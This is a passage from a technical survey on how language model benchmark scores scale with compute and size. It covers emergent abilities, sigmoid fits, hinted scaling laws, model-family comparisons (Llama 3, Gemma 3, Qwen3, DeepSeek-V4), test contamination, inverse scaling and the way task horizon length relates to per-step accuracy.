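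These results seem to conflict with the 2-point errors that Krajewski and colleagues reported because the two teams asked different questions. Krajewski's team at Apple chose twelve popular benchmarks and discarded scores near chance, whereas Lourie and colleagues kept every task in the earlier study. Lourie's team also counted a curve that stays flat and then climbs as irregular, even though a sigmoid can be fitted to it afterward. The 39% is therefore not a failure rate for forecasts on well-chosen tests. Still, a forecaster has to establish a trend for each task before relying on it, and should be suspicious of a paper that shows only the tasks where the trend held.

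Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), including three members of the same group, replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. The network receives the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities the language model gives to each word of a sample text, and predicts accuracy for the remaining 80%. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a conventional sigmoid.

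The sigmoid used the true future loss, so all of its error came from the second stage, predicting accuracy from loss. On model families unlike those in the training data, its errors were about four times as large. This is strong evidence that average loss leaves out much of what determines a benchmark score. The network forecasts the rest of a run already under way, so it can't replace a scaling law for predicting how a 400B model will score when the largest model anyone has started training is 70B.

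### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Accuracy is hardest to forecast on tasks where small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well, a pattern known as emergent abilities. GPT-3's jump on MMLU between its third and fourth sizes fits this pattern. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect sudden changes in the models or result from how people measure them.

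Scoring can create a jump in accuracy even when models improve steadily. Suppose the answer to a problem is a five-digit number, a model gets each digit right with the same independent probability, and only a fully correct number earns a mark. As the probability per digit rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.03% to 1%, 8% and 33%. Counting correct digits instead would show smooth progress from the start.

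Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold. If a model gives the top wrong option a probability of 35%, raising the right option from 20% to 30% doesn't change the score, but raising it to 40% makes the answer correct. Truong and colleagues note that accuracy can jump while the average probability of the correct choice improves more predictably.

When the tested models are far apart in size, a steep but continuous rise in accuracy can also look like a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues used nearly 80 models instead of four and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth sigmoid, which they could predict from models weaker than Llama 2 7B.

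Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. Lourie and colleagues cite work on improvements that remained "stubbornly emergent", and Krajewski and colleagues cite other researchers who found that some tasks begin to improve only once loss falls below a threshold. For these tasks, results from models that haven't reached the threshold show no trend to extrapolate. Many reported jumps come from the scoring or from sparse data, but a forecaster can't assume that a particular jump will.

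The jump still matters even if a smoother metric shows gradual improvement. Someone who needs a correct five-digit number can't use one with only four correct digits, so for them the ability does appear quickly. The smoother metric is useful mainly as an early sign that the ability is coming.

### Forecasting from scores near zero

Near-zero scores make forecasts unreliable even when the underlying curve is a perfect sigmoid. Suppose two models, the second using ten times the compute of the first, score 0.5% and 2% on a hard test. A sigmoid through those points, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, predicts 58% after another thousandfold increase in compute. If the second model had scored 1% instead, a one-point difference that chance can easily produce, the prediction would be 8%.

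van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, ran into an extreme case. They fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest models of the Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics contest. It predicted that the 32B model would solve close to 100% of the problems, when the true figure was 12%.

One way to forecast accuracy is to give small models varying amounts of help with the test problems. The model may see the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words masked at random. A third version blends the model's next-token scores with those of a stronger model that has the solution. Researchers vary the amount of help, H, and fit one surface to all the results. In this fit, accuracy is a sigmoid of β₁C + β₂H + β₃ with adjustable upper and lower limits, where C is the logarithm of compute or model size. More help raises scores much as more scale does.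 Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test, where models get no help.

The best test used Delphi, an open series of models that a single team trained with one recipe and compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. The largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The third version of the method predicted that score to within 3 points, using models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute reduced the error only to 12 points. Across all the model families and tests in the study, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

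This study provides some of the best evidence that models improve even while their benchmark scores stay near the floor. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model trained with more than 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored over 7% on GSM8K, although without hints the models stayed near the floor until 10²² FLOPs. The main weakness is that Delphi was the only series in the study built for this kind of comparison. The method also needed several training runs at each compute budget. With only the original runs, mostly one per budget, the third version's average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires worked solutions, which become scarce as tests approach the limits of what people can solve.

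### What post-training can reach

All the training experiments so far concern base models or fixed sets of released models. Users mostly use models after post-training, which can change scores greatly without adding to pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the best results that developers get from a given base model. They collected scores for about 7,000 open models on six benchmarks and fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, the fitted score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

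The researchers then checked whether boundaries fitted to one period's models held for the next period's. On four benchmarks they did, with the share of new models below the boundary staying within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. However, a boundary set far too high would also meet that standard, because all the models would fall below it and the share would be only 2 points off. A second measure, which also accounts for how far scores lie from the boundary, was stable on the same four benchmarks. The check covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it tested forecasts over time and not forecasts for larger models.

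In mathematics, by contrast, the boundary rose from period to period. Between the start and end of the data, the estimated best score for a 13B model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Post-training and longer pretraining have brought small models close to the top of a hard reasoning test, but large models still have an advantage on a test that draws more on stored knowledge. This fits the evidence that parameters matter more for storing facts than for carrying out procedures.

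Greater size could add few percentage points to the late 13B models' accuracy on MATH, but the estimated effect of size on log-odds in the final period was larger on MATH (0.76 per unit of log parameters) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47).

### Why a plateau is hard to predict

Claims that models are approaching a limit usually rest on a curve that has started to flatten, but very different curves can fit the same measured scores. In the invented example below, a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis and two sigmoids all pass exactly through the first three scores.

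| Relative compute | Straight line | Sigmoid from 0 to 100% | Sigmoid from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Limit | none | 100% | 80% |

After another tenfold increase in compute, the three forecasts are still within 2 points of each other, less than the typical error of the methods described above. But one curve levels off at 80%, another at 100%, and the straight line never does, though it would have to bend before 100%. A claim of a plateau depends on the height at which the curve flattens, called its asymptote. This is the least certain quantity in the fit because it depends on the part of the curve that nobody has observed.

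Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14B base model by reinforcement learning in two runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. For each run, they fitted a straight line and a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute to the scores from the first 200 training steps. Both fitted those scores closely, and the two were often almost indistinguishable over that range. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

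Performance in the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. In the run with added coding problems, it leveled off as the sigmoid predicted, and the straight line increasingly overstated the scores. Different formulas forecast the two runs best, even though the runs started from the same model and shared most of their data. The study concerns reinforcement learning on a model of fixed size, but the same statistical problem arises in forecasts based on pretraining compute or parameter count.

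A fitted plateau can also result from how difficulty is distributed across a benchmark's questions. Truong and colleagues give each question its own difficulty and treat a benchmark score as the average of one sigmoid per question. In their data, from 6,612 saved versions of models and 37,682 questions, the underlying ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. If a hypothetical test had 60 easy questions and 40 very hard ones, a steady rise in ability would lift the score to about 60%, where it would stall until the hard questions came within reach. A single sigmoid fitted during the stall would wrongly put the ceiling near 60%.

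Several of the more successful forecasts avoid estimating the accuracy ceiling from the point where gains start to slow. Krajewski and colleagues set the ceiling at 100% in their main formula, and van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to observe higher scores directly. A known rate of errors in the answer key can also justify a ceiling below 100%. Without such a reason, or scores from well beyond the point where gains slow, a flattening curve can support a forecast for the next modest increase in scale but provides very little evidence about where improvement will stop.

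## Open model families compared across sizes

With a family of released models, researchers can measure how scores change with size instead of predicting a larger model's score from smaller ones. Models in a family usually have similar architectures, training text and test settings, so most of the difference in their scores comes from size. But some developers train their small models on less text or train them to copy larger ones, and in those families the difference also reflects training.

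### Llama 3 from 8B to 405B

Llama 3 is unusually easy to compare across sizes because all three models are dense and were trained on about the same amount of text, although it dates from 2024 and newer models have long overtaken it. The scores in the table come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. They are for the base models, because Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones in post-training. Each gain is in percentage points, followed by the share of the smaller model's errors that the larger one removed. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

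| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B | Gain, 8B to 70B | Gain, 70B to 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.7% | 79.3% | 85.2% | 12.6 (38%) | 5.9 (29%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.1% | 53.8% | 61.6% | 16.7 (27%) | 7.8 (17%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.2% | 81.6% | 85.9% | 17.4 (49%) | 4.3 (23%) |
| GSM8K | 57.2% | 83.7% | 89.0% | 26.5 (62%) | 5.3 (33%) |
| MATH | 20.3% | 41.4% | 53.8% | 21.1 (26%) | 12.4 (21%) |
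| CommonsenseQA | 75.0% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 9.1 (36%) | 1.7 (11%) |
| WinoGrande | 75.7% | 83.5% | 82.2% | 7.8 (32%) | −1.3 (−8%) |
| Social IQa | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.7% | 2.7 (5%) | 1.5 (3%) |

The second gain is smaller on every test and by every measure, partly because the second step is a smaller increase in parameters (5.8-fold, compared with 8.8-fold for the first). When both steps are rescaled to a tenfold increase, the share of errors removed hardly changes on MATH (28%, then 27%) and falls from 40% to 36% on MMLU. It falls much more on GSM8K, from 64% to 40%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, from 51% to 30%.

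The second increase in model size brought almost no improvement on the commonsense tests. The drop on WinoGrande is within the margin of error, which Meta puts at about 1.8 points for each score. All three models scored well below people on WinoGrande and Social IQa, so both tests had room for higher scores, although Meta describes its commonsense benchmarks as "likely saturated". The question format may be holding down the Social IQa scores, since changing the format altered the trend on CommonsenseQA in the experiments that Lourie and colleagues compared.

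Meta's tables of base-model scores for Llama 3 leave out HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The public Open LLM Leaderboard includes both, but only for the 8B and 70B models. Between these sizes, HellaSwag rose from 82.0% to 88.0% and MMLU from 66.5% to 79.2%, but TruthfulQA only from 44.0% to 45.6%. Human writing contains the same misconceptions, so a larger base model is not necessarily more truthful. Among the leaderboard's other families, TruthfulQA scores rose with size in Alibaba's Qwen1.5, from 38.3% at 0.5B to 59.6% at 72B, but fell in the research group EleutherAI's Pythia, from 47.5% at 70 million parameters to 33.0% at 12B. The small gain for Llama 3 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

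### Families from 2025 and 2026

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind trained the bigger Gemma 3 models on more text. This difference in training data can distort a comparison by size. All four models were trained by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's predictions. The scores below are for the models after post-training. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that models must answer from memory.

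| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 4 trillion | 12 trillion | 14 trillion |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.7% | 43.6% | 60.6% | 67.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 19.2% | 30.8% | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 75.6% | 83.8% | 89.0% |
| SimpleQA | 2.2% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, the gain per tenfold increase in training compute barely declines, from 17.8 points between 4B and 12B to 16.5 between 12B and 27B. The raw gain falls much more, from 17.0 points to 6.9, mostly because the second step added less compute. Google tripled the training text in the first step and added only a sixth in the second, so compute grew ninefold and then 2.6-fold, excluding the compute used to run the teacher model. On GPQA Diamond, the gain per tenfold increase falls from 10.6 points to 3.6, although the gain in the second step amounts to only three more correct answers out of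 198.

Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the base versions of a dense 32B model and a 235B mixture-of-experts model that activates 22B parameters per token. The larger model scores 4.2 points higher on MMLU (87.8%), 2.6 points higher on MMLU-Pro (68.2%) and 1.5 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard (88.9%), but it answers four fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly. Its largest gain on these benchmarks is on MATH, from 61.6% to 71.8%, even though it uses about a third fewer parameters per token. The MATH result does not fit well with the idea that total parameters mainly help with memory and active parameters with reasoning.

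The best recent counterpart to Llama 3's step from 70B to 405B is a pair of mixture-of-experts models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes Flash, with 284B parameters (13B active), and Pro, with 1.6 trillion (49B active). Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as Flash, close to the ratio of 5.8 between the two Llama models. DeepSeek trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion, with largely the same settings, and ran the same tests on both base models. FACTS Parametric, like SimpleQA, tests recall of facts.

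| Benchmark | Flash | Pro | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | 33.9% | 62.6% | 28.7 | 43% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 30.1% | 55.2% | 25.1 | 36% |
| MATH | 57.4% | 64.5% | 7.1 | 17% |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.3% | 73.5% | 5.2 | 16% |
| HellaSwag | 85.7% | 88.0% | 2.3 | 16% |
| WinoGrande | 79.5% | 81.5% | 2.0 | 10% |
| MMLU | 88.7% | 90.1% | 1.4 | 12% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 86.9% | 87.5% | 0.6 | 5% |

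The larger model scores only slightly higher than Flash on MMLU, WinoGrande and BIG-Bench Hard, but it makes over a third fewer errors on the two recall tests. The drop in errors fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that the amount of knowledge a model can store grows in proportion to its parameter count. On TriviaQA, an older test of general knowledge, the gain is only 2.8 points, probably because Flash already stores most of the facts tested.

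Better data and methods can make up for having far fewer parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published a few months later, describes a model that activates far fewer parameters than V4-Pro, yet its base version scores 74.1% on MMLU-Pro against Pro's 73.5%. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists MMLU scores that show the same change over a longer period for base models of 7B or 8B parameters: 45.3% for Llama 2 in 2023, 66.7% for Llama 3 in 2024 and 76.1% for Mistral's Ministral 3 in 2025. That 31-point rise is larger than the 18.5-point gap between Llama 3's smallest and largest models. After post-training, the 405B Llama 3 model scored 73.3% on MMLU-Pro. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) lists 79.1% for Qwen3.5 4B, a reasoning model with about a hundredth of the parameters.

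New methods make up for smaller size less well on tests that depend on stored facts. After post-training, the 4B Gemma 3 model outscores the 27B Gemma 2 model on MATH (75.6% to 55.6%) but scores lower on MMLU-Pro (43.6% to 56.9%) and SimpleQA (4.0% to 9.2%).

### Why a curve can flatten without a limit to scale

Wrong answer keys limit scores, but they explain less of the flattening than one might expect. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, according to an estimate from MMLU-Redux, a 2024 version whose questions people rechecked by hand. The larger models' lead doesn't grow on the corrected version, as it should if those errors were holding them back. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads Flash by 1.4 points on both versions, and the 235B Qwen3 model leads the 32B one by 4.2 points on MMLU and 4.0 on MMLU-Redux. On GSM8K, V4-Pro's base model misses 7.4% of problems, although Cobbe and colleagues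 estimated that fewer than 2% are broken.

Test questions can also leak into the training text. Meta checked for this by looking for eight-token sequences that appear in both a test item and the training data. It flagged an item when such sequences covered enough of it, then compared scores on the full test with scores on the unflagged items. The last three columns show how many points the flagged items appeared to add to the full-test score.

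| Benchmark | Items flagged | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| Social IQa | 63% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |

On HellaSwag, leakage seems to raise all three models' scores by about the same amount. That would preserve the gaps between them but push every score closer to the maximum, where further points are harder to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, the apparent boost from leakage grows with model size. It rises by 5 points from 70B to 405B, more than the 4.3-point gain in the score itself. If that estimate is right, leakage makes size look more useful on this benchmark than it is. The estimate is shaky, though, because it rests on the 5% of items that Meta did not flag, which may come from an unusual mix of tasks. WinoGrande has hardly any apparent leakage, so its flat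 score from 70B to 405B needs another explanation.

*Encyclo-K* (2025) combines statements of knowledge into new test questions, so a model is less likely to have seen the finished questions before. Qwen3 models with 4B, 8B and 14B parameters scored 23.6%, 26.8% and 30.8%. The second gain is larger than the first, although the second increase in size is proportionally smaller. However, all three scores are low, and gains often accelerate in that range.

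Surface cues are a subtler problem because they let a model find the right answer without solving the question. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, in a task that asks which shape a set of drawing commands produces. The answer is a triangle whenever the commands include exactly three straight lines, so a model only has to count the lines. HellaSwag's machine-written wrong endings may also have a recognizable style. Researchers can measure such cues by hiding the question and showing only the possible answers. When a team at DeepMind did this in 2021, large models still scored well above chance on HellaSwag. A cue that an 8B model already detects raises scores at all sizes and leaves less room for better understanding to increase them, whereas a cue that only larger models detect would exaggerate the benefit of size.

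### Which tasks gain least from size

By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, so Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one of the same kind. The new tasks include counting objects in a very long list full of distractions and picking the funniest caption for a cartoon. Nearly all the tasks have 200 questions. To study size, the researchers compared Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash, two closed models whose parameter counts Google has not published. The table also includes two sizes of Gemma 3, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3-mini.

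| Task | Flash-Lite | Flash | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal understanding | 52.5% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 51.5% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Cartoon captions | 13.5% | 11.0% | 7.0% | 15.0% | 23.0% | 16.0% |
| Resolving pronouns | 50.0% | 48.3% | 33.3% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| Sarcasm | 27.0% | 37.5% | 14.0% | 24.0% | 38.5% | 24.0% |
| Logic puzzles | 32.0% | 44.5% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 67.5% |
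| Sorting words | 12.5% | 26.0% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 22.0% | 77.5% |
| Counting objects | 4.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 90.0% |

Kazemi and colleagues compared the two Gemini models and found the smallest gains on humor, commonsense and causal reasoning, and the largest on tasks that require many steps or an algorithm. Sarcasm was an exception, but each item combines three separate judgments, and the researchers suggest the larger model may simply be better at handling several questions at once.

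The Gemma 3 scores only partly fit this pattern. From 4B to 27B, scores rise by 16 points on resolving pronouns and just 3 on sorting words, and stay at zero on counting objects. The 27B model scores about as well as both Gemini models on pronouns and causal understanding, so these skills may improve at smaller sizes and then level off. Counting objects may start to improve only in models stronger than the 27B model. If so, which tasks gain least depends on the range of sizes tested. Differences of a few points mean little here, since a score near 50% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points.

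The differences between OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason, and GPT-4o are far larger and much more uneven than those between the two Gemini models. o3-mini beats GPT-4o by more than 80 points at counting objects, but scores the same on causal understanding and lower on captions and sarcasm. The two OpenAI models differ in more than reasoning training, and the figures date from early 2025. Still, the tasks that hardly benefited from reasoning were mostly the ones where Gemini Flash had no clear advantage over Flash-Lite.

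On some language tasks, scores stop rising with model size while they are still low. *BeDiscovER* (2025) tests whether models can identify how two pieces of text relate, for instance whether one gives a reason for the other. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, scores on one English dataset rose from 22.6 at 0.6B to 43.1 at 14B, then reached only 43.2 at 32B. Scores on two other English datasets rose by less than one point each between 14B and 32B. These scores are too far below 100 for the maximum score to explain the plateau, although inconsistent labels might lower the highest achievable score. Distillation may also have narrowed the gap between the two sizes, because Alibaba trained the 14B model to imitate larger Qwen3 models in post-training.

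### When smaller models win

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public competition, found 11 tasks with this effect, many of which contained misleading patterns or distracting information. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary benchmarks. Hakim tested 31 models, from 0.5B to 405B parameters, on 1,485 problems from GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and three other tests, and counted a problem as inverse when models of up to 10B parameters beat models of at least 70B by more than 5 points on average. This happened on 115 problems (7.7%), with an average gap of 28.4 points. Larger models won on 715.

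Hakim attributes the losses to overlong answers, in which large models elaborate until they make mistakes. To test this, Hakim gave seven models the 115 problems again and told them to be brief. The four larger models improved from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three smaller ones fell about 3 points from 84.4%. The larger models overtook the smaller ones on the selected problems from GSM8K and from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, but on reading comprehension the gap widened slightly.

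Hakim's method of selecting problems probably inflates both results. The paper refers to 11 large models but lists only four with 70B parameters or more, so one wrong answer lowers the large models' average on a problem by 25 points. If each large model had a 90% chance of solving any given problem, each small model had an 80% chance, and their errors were independent, at least two of the four large models would fail by chance on about 5% of problems. The large models would average 50% or less on those problems, while the small ones would average roughly 80%. The problems would therefore count as inverse even though each large model had a better chance of solving them than each small model. Hakim observed a rate of 7.7%, which is not far above 5%.

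Hakim's brevity experiment is also hard to interpret because it used problems that large models had failed and small ones had solved. Almost any change to the prompt would alter some of those answers, so the large models' scores would tend to rise and the small models' scores to fall, as happened in the experiment. The reversals on GSM8K and MMLU, based on 13 and 11 problems, are also unsurprising if large models are usually better at such problems. A fairer test would use one set of models to find problems on which small models do better, then test brevity on another set, or would compare the request for brevity with an unrelated change of wording.

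Over-long answers may still be part of the explanation. The experiment capped answers at 512 tokens and marked a response wrong if the program could not find a clear answer, so a rambling response could be marked wrong even when its reasoning was sound. Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out for the selected problems. Even if the whole 26-point improvement were real, it would apply to only 7.7% of problems and raise the large models' overall score by only about 2 points, which is about as much as the larger model gained on several of the commonsense tests above.

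### Reinforcement learning on small and large base models

Larger base models might gain more from reinforcement learning, since a model that almost never solves a problem earns few rewards. Released model families rarely allow a fair comparison, because developers often train their small models differently. Alibaba used reinforcement learning for its largest Qwen3 models but trained the smaller ones by distillation from a strong teacher model, which it found gave them better results with less compute.

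In DeepSeek's 2025 work on its R1 reasoning model, reinforcement learning raised a 671B-parameter base model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest to 71%, but a 32B Qwen base model's score to only 47%. The two base models came from different developers, so size is not the only possible cause of the gap. The same 32B model reached 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions written by R1. This suggests that the 32B model was large enough to reach the higher score, but could not easily get there through reinforcement learning alone.

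A small model may not be able to apply what it learns from a teacher model to other kinds of reasoning. On a 460-question sample of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Kazemi and colleagues found that R1 scored 37.2% and the distilled 32B model scored 15.4%. On object counting, R1 scored 76.5% and the distilled model 4.0%. Some of these failures may be unfinished answers, since the researchers found that models scoring below chance often ran on so long that no answer could be extracted.

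Within Qwen3, larger models tend to gain more from writing out their reasoning. In *BeDiscovER*, doing so added about 6 points for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, 12.5 for the 4B model and 9 for the 8B model. In *Encyclo-K*, it added 5.5 points at 4B and 7.2 at 8B. These models were trained to reason this way largely by distillation, so the figures measure the effect of written reasoning more than the effect of reinforcement learning. They also cover only models up to 8B, far smaller than those for which the benefits of scale are most disputed.

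## Small gains in accuracy and the length of tasks

Most tests that compare model sizes score one short answer at a time, and on many of them the largest models gain only a few points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that such tests understate the benefits of scale. Much valuable work takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result, so a slightly more accurate model may be able to finish much longer tasks.

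### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with the same probability p, whatever happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes H steps with probability p^H. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H is called the horizon length.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
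|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point but makes the horizon ten times longer. When step accuracy p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Horizons can therefore keep doubling while accuracy gains shrink. For example, horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps at 50% success require step accuracies of 91.7%, 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%.

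The formula only re-expresses the error rate, so a small reduction in errors lengthens the horizon only slightly. On CommonsenseQA, the 405B Llama 3 model made 11% fewer errors than the 70B one. If each question were a step in a longer task, the horizon would rise from 4.0 questions to 4.5. The argument also holds only if errors keep falling towards zero. If one step in a thousand fails for a reason no model can fix, such as an ambiguous instruction, the horizon can't exceed 693 steps.

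Lengthening the horizon through scale alone also takes a lot of compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the 90-fold increase in training compute that halves avoidable loss also roughly halves the error rate. If that increase is split evenly between parameters and text, each doubling of the horizon takes roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the text. A model family might then go from 100 steps at 8B parameters to 200 at 80B and 400 at 800B. The second tenfold increase adds twice as many steps as the first, but the gain per billion added parameters falls from 1.4 steps to 0.3.

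### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how reliably models carry out a plan, separately from what they know and how well they plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first two words were "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies would be 88 and then 57. The models had to give each total without writing out any working.

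The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, using 100 sequences of words. All except the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total right for many more turns, and the improvement showed no sign of slowing as size increased. Testing only the first turn would have missed nearly all of this difference.

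Even so, the best model, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. When the researchers tested each skill separately, looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers caused almost no errors. The difficulty was in combining the two while keeping a running total.

Larger models still lasted longer when they could write out their reasoning before answering and received ten words per turn. Sampling a 12B Gemma model several times and taking the most common answer helped only slightly and did not make it as reliable as a larger model.

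Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family. Their largest model in these comparisons had 32B parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the gains continue beyond 70B. Some of the larger models' advantage may also come from following instructions better. Smaller models more often broke the required answer format, which counted as a mistake. For example, Qwen3 8B sometimes wrote out a sum instead of giving only the total.

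### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that p is constant, but the models' accuracy fell as the task went on. It may have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because the conversation contained earlier mistakes. To separate these two effects, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

With an error-free history, models above 200B parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones did worse. Increasing model size therefore largely removed the effect of task length, at least over 100 turns. But the next answer still became less accurate as the researchers inserted more errors into the history, even for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are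 trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models didn't show this effect and were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, still made more errors after a flawed history when asked to think step by step. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model toward right answers instead of likely continuations, or that deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation may help. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to reason mainly by distillation, so a model apparently doesn't need its own reinforcement learning to avoid the effect.

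Hiding old turns from ordinary models also helped. That works for a running sum, where the next total depends only on the last one, but many tasks require information from much earlier turns.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning outside the experiment. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents, looking for cases where an agent built on its own earlier mistakes. They found a similar pattern in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33% on WebShop (shopping) and 20% on GAIA (general assistant tasks). These figures depend on the researchers' judgment of what went wrong, so they are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

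### How far the 2025 frontier models got

In a separate test, each model received all the words at once and had to return a single total. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. The values in the last column come from applying the horizon formula in reverse.

| Model | Longest list | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
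| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The best and worst implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect reliably, but GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The developers have not published these models' sizes, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from scale.

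Two DeepSeek models with the same number of parameters give a clearer comparison. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 because it reasoned first.

### Time horizons on software tasks

A running sum is a poor model of most long work, partly because several people could each add up a section of the list. The nonprofit METR uses more realistic tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a long task is one that can't easily be divided, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be a long task when each fix reveals a new problem.

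METR measures a task's length by the time human experts need for it. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times per task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Models usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

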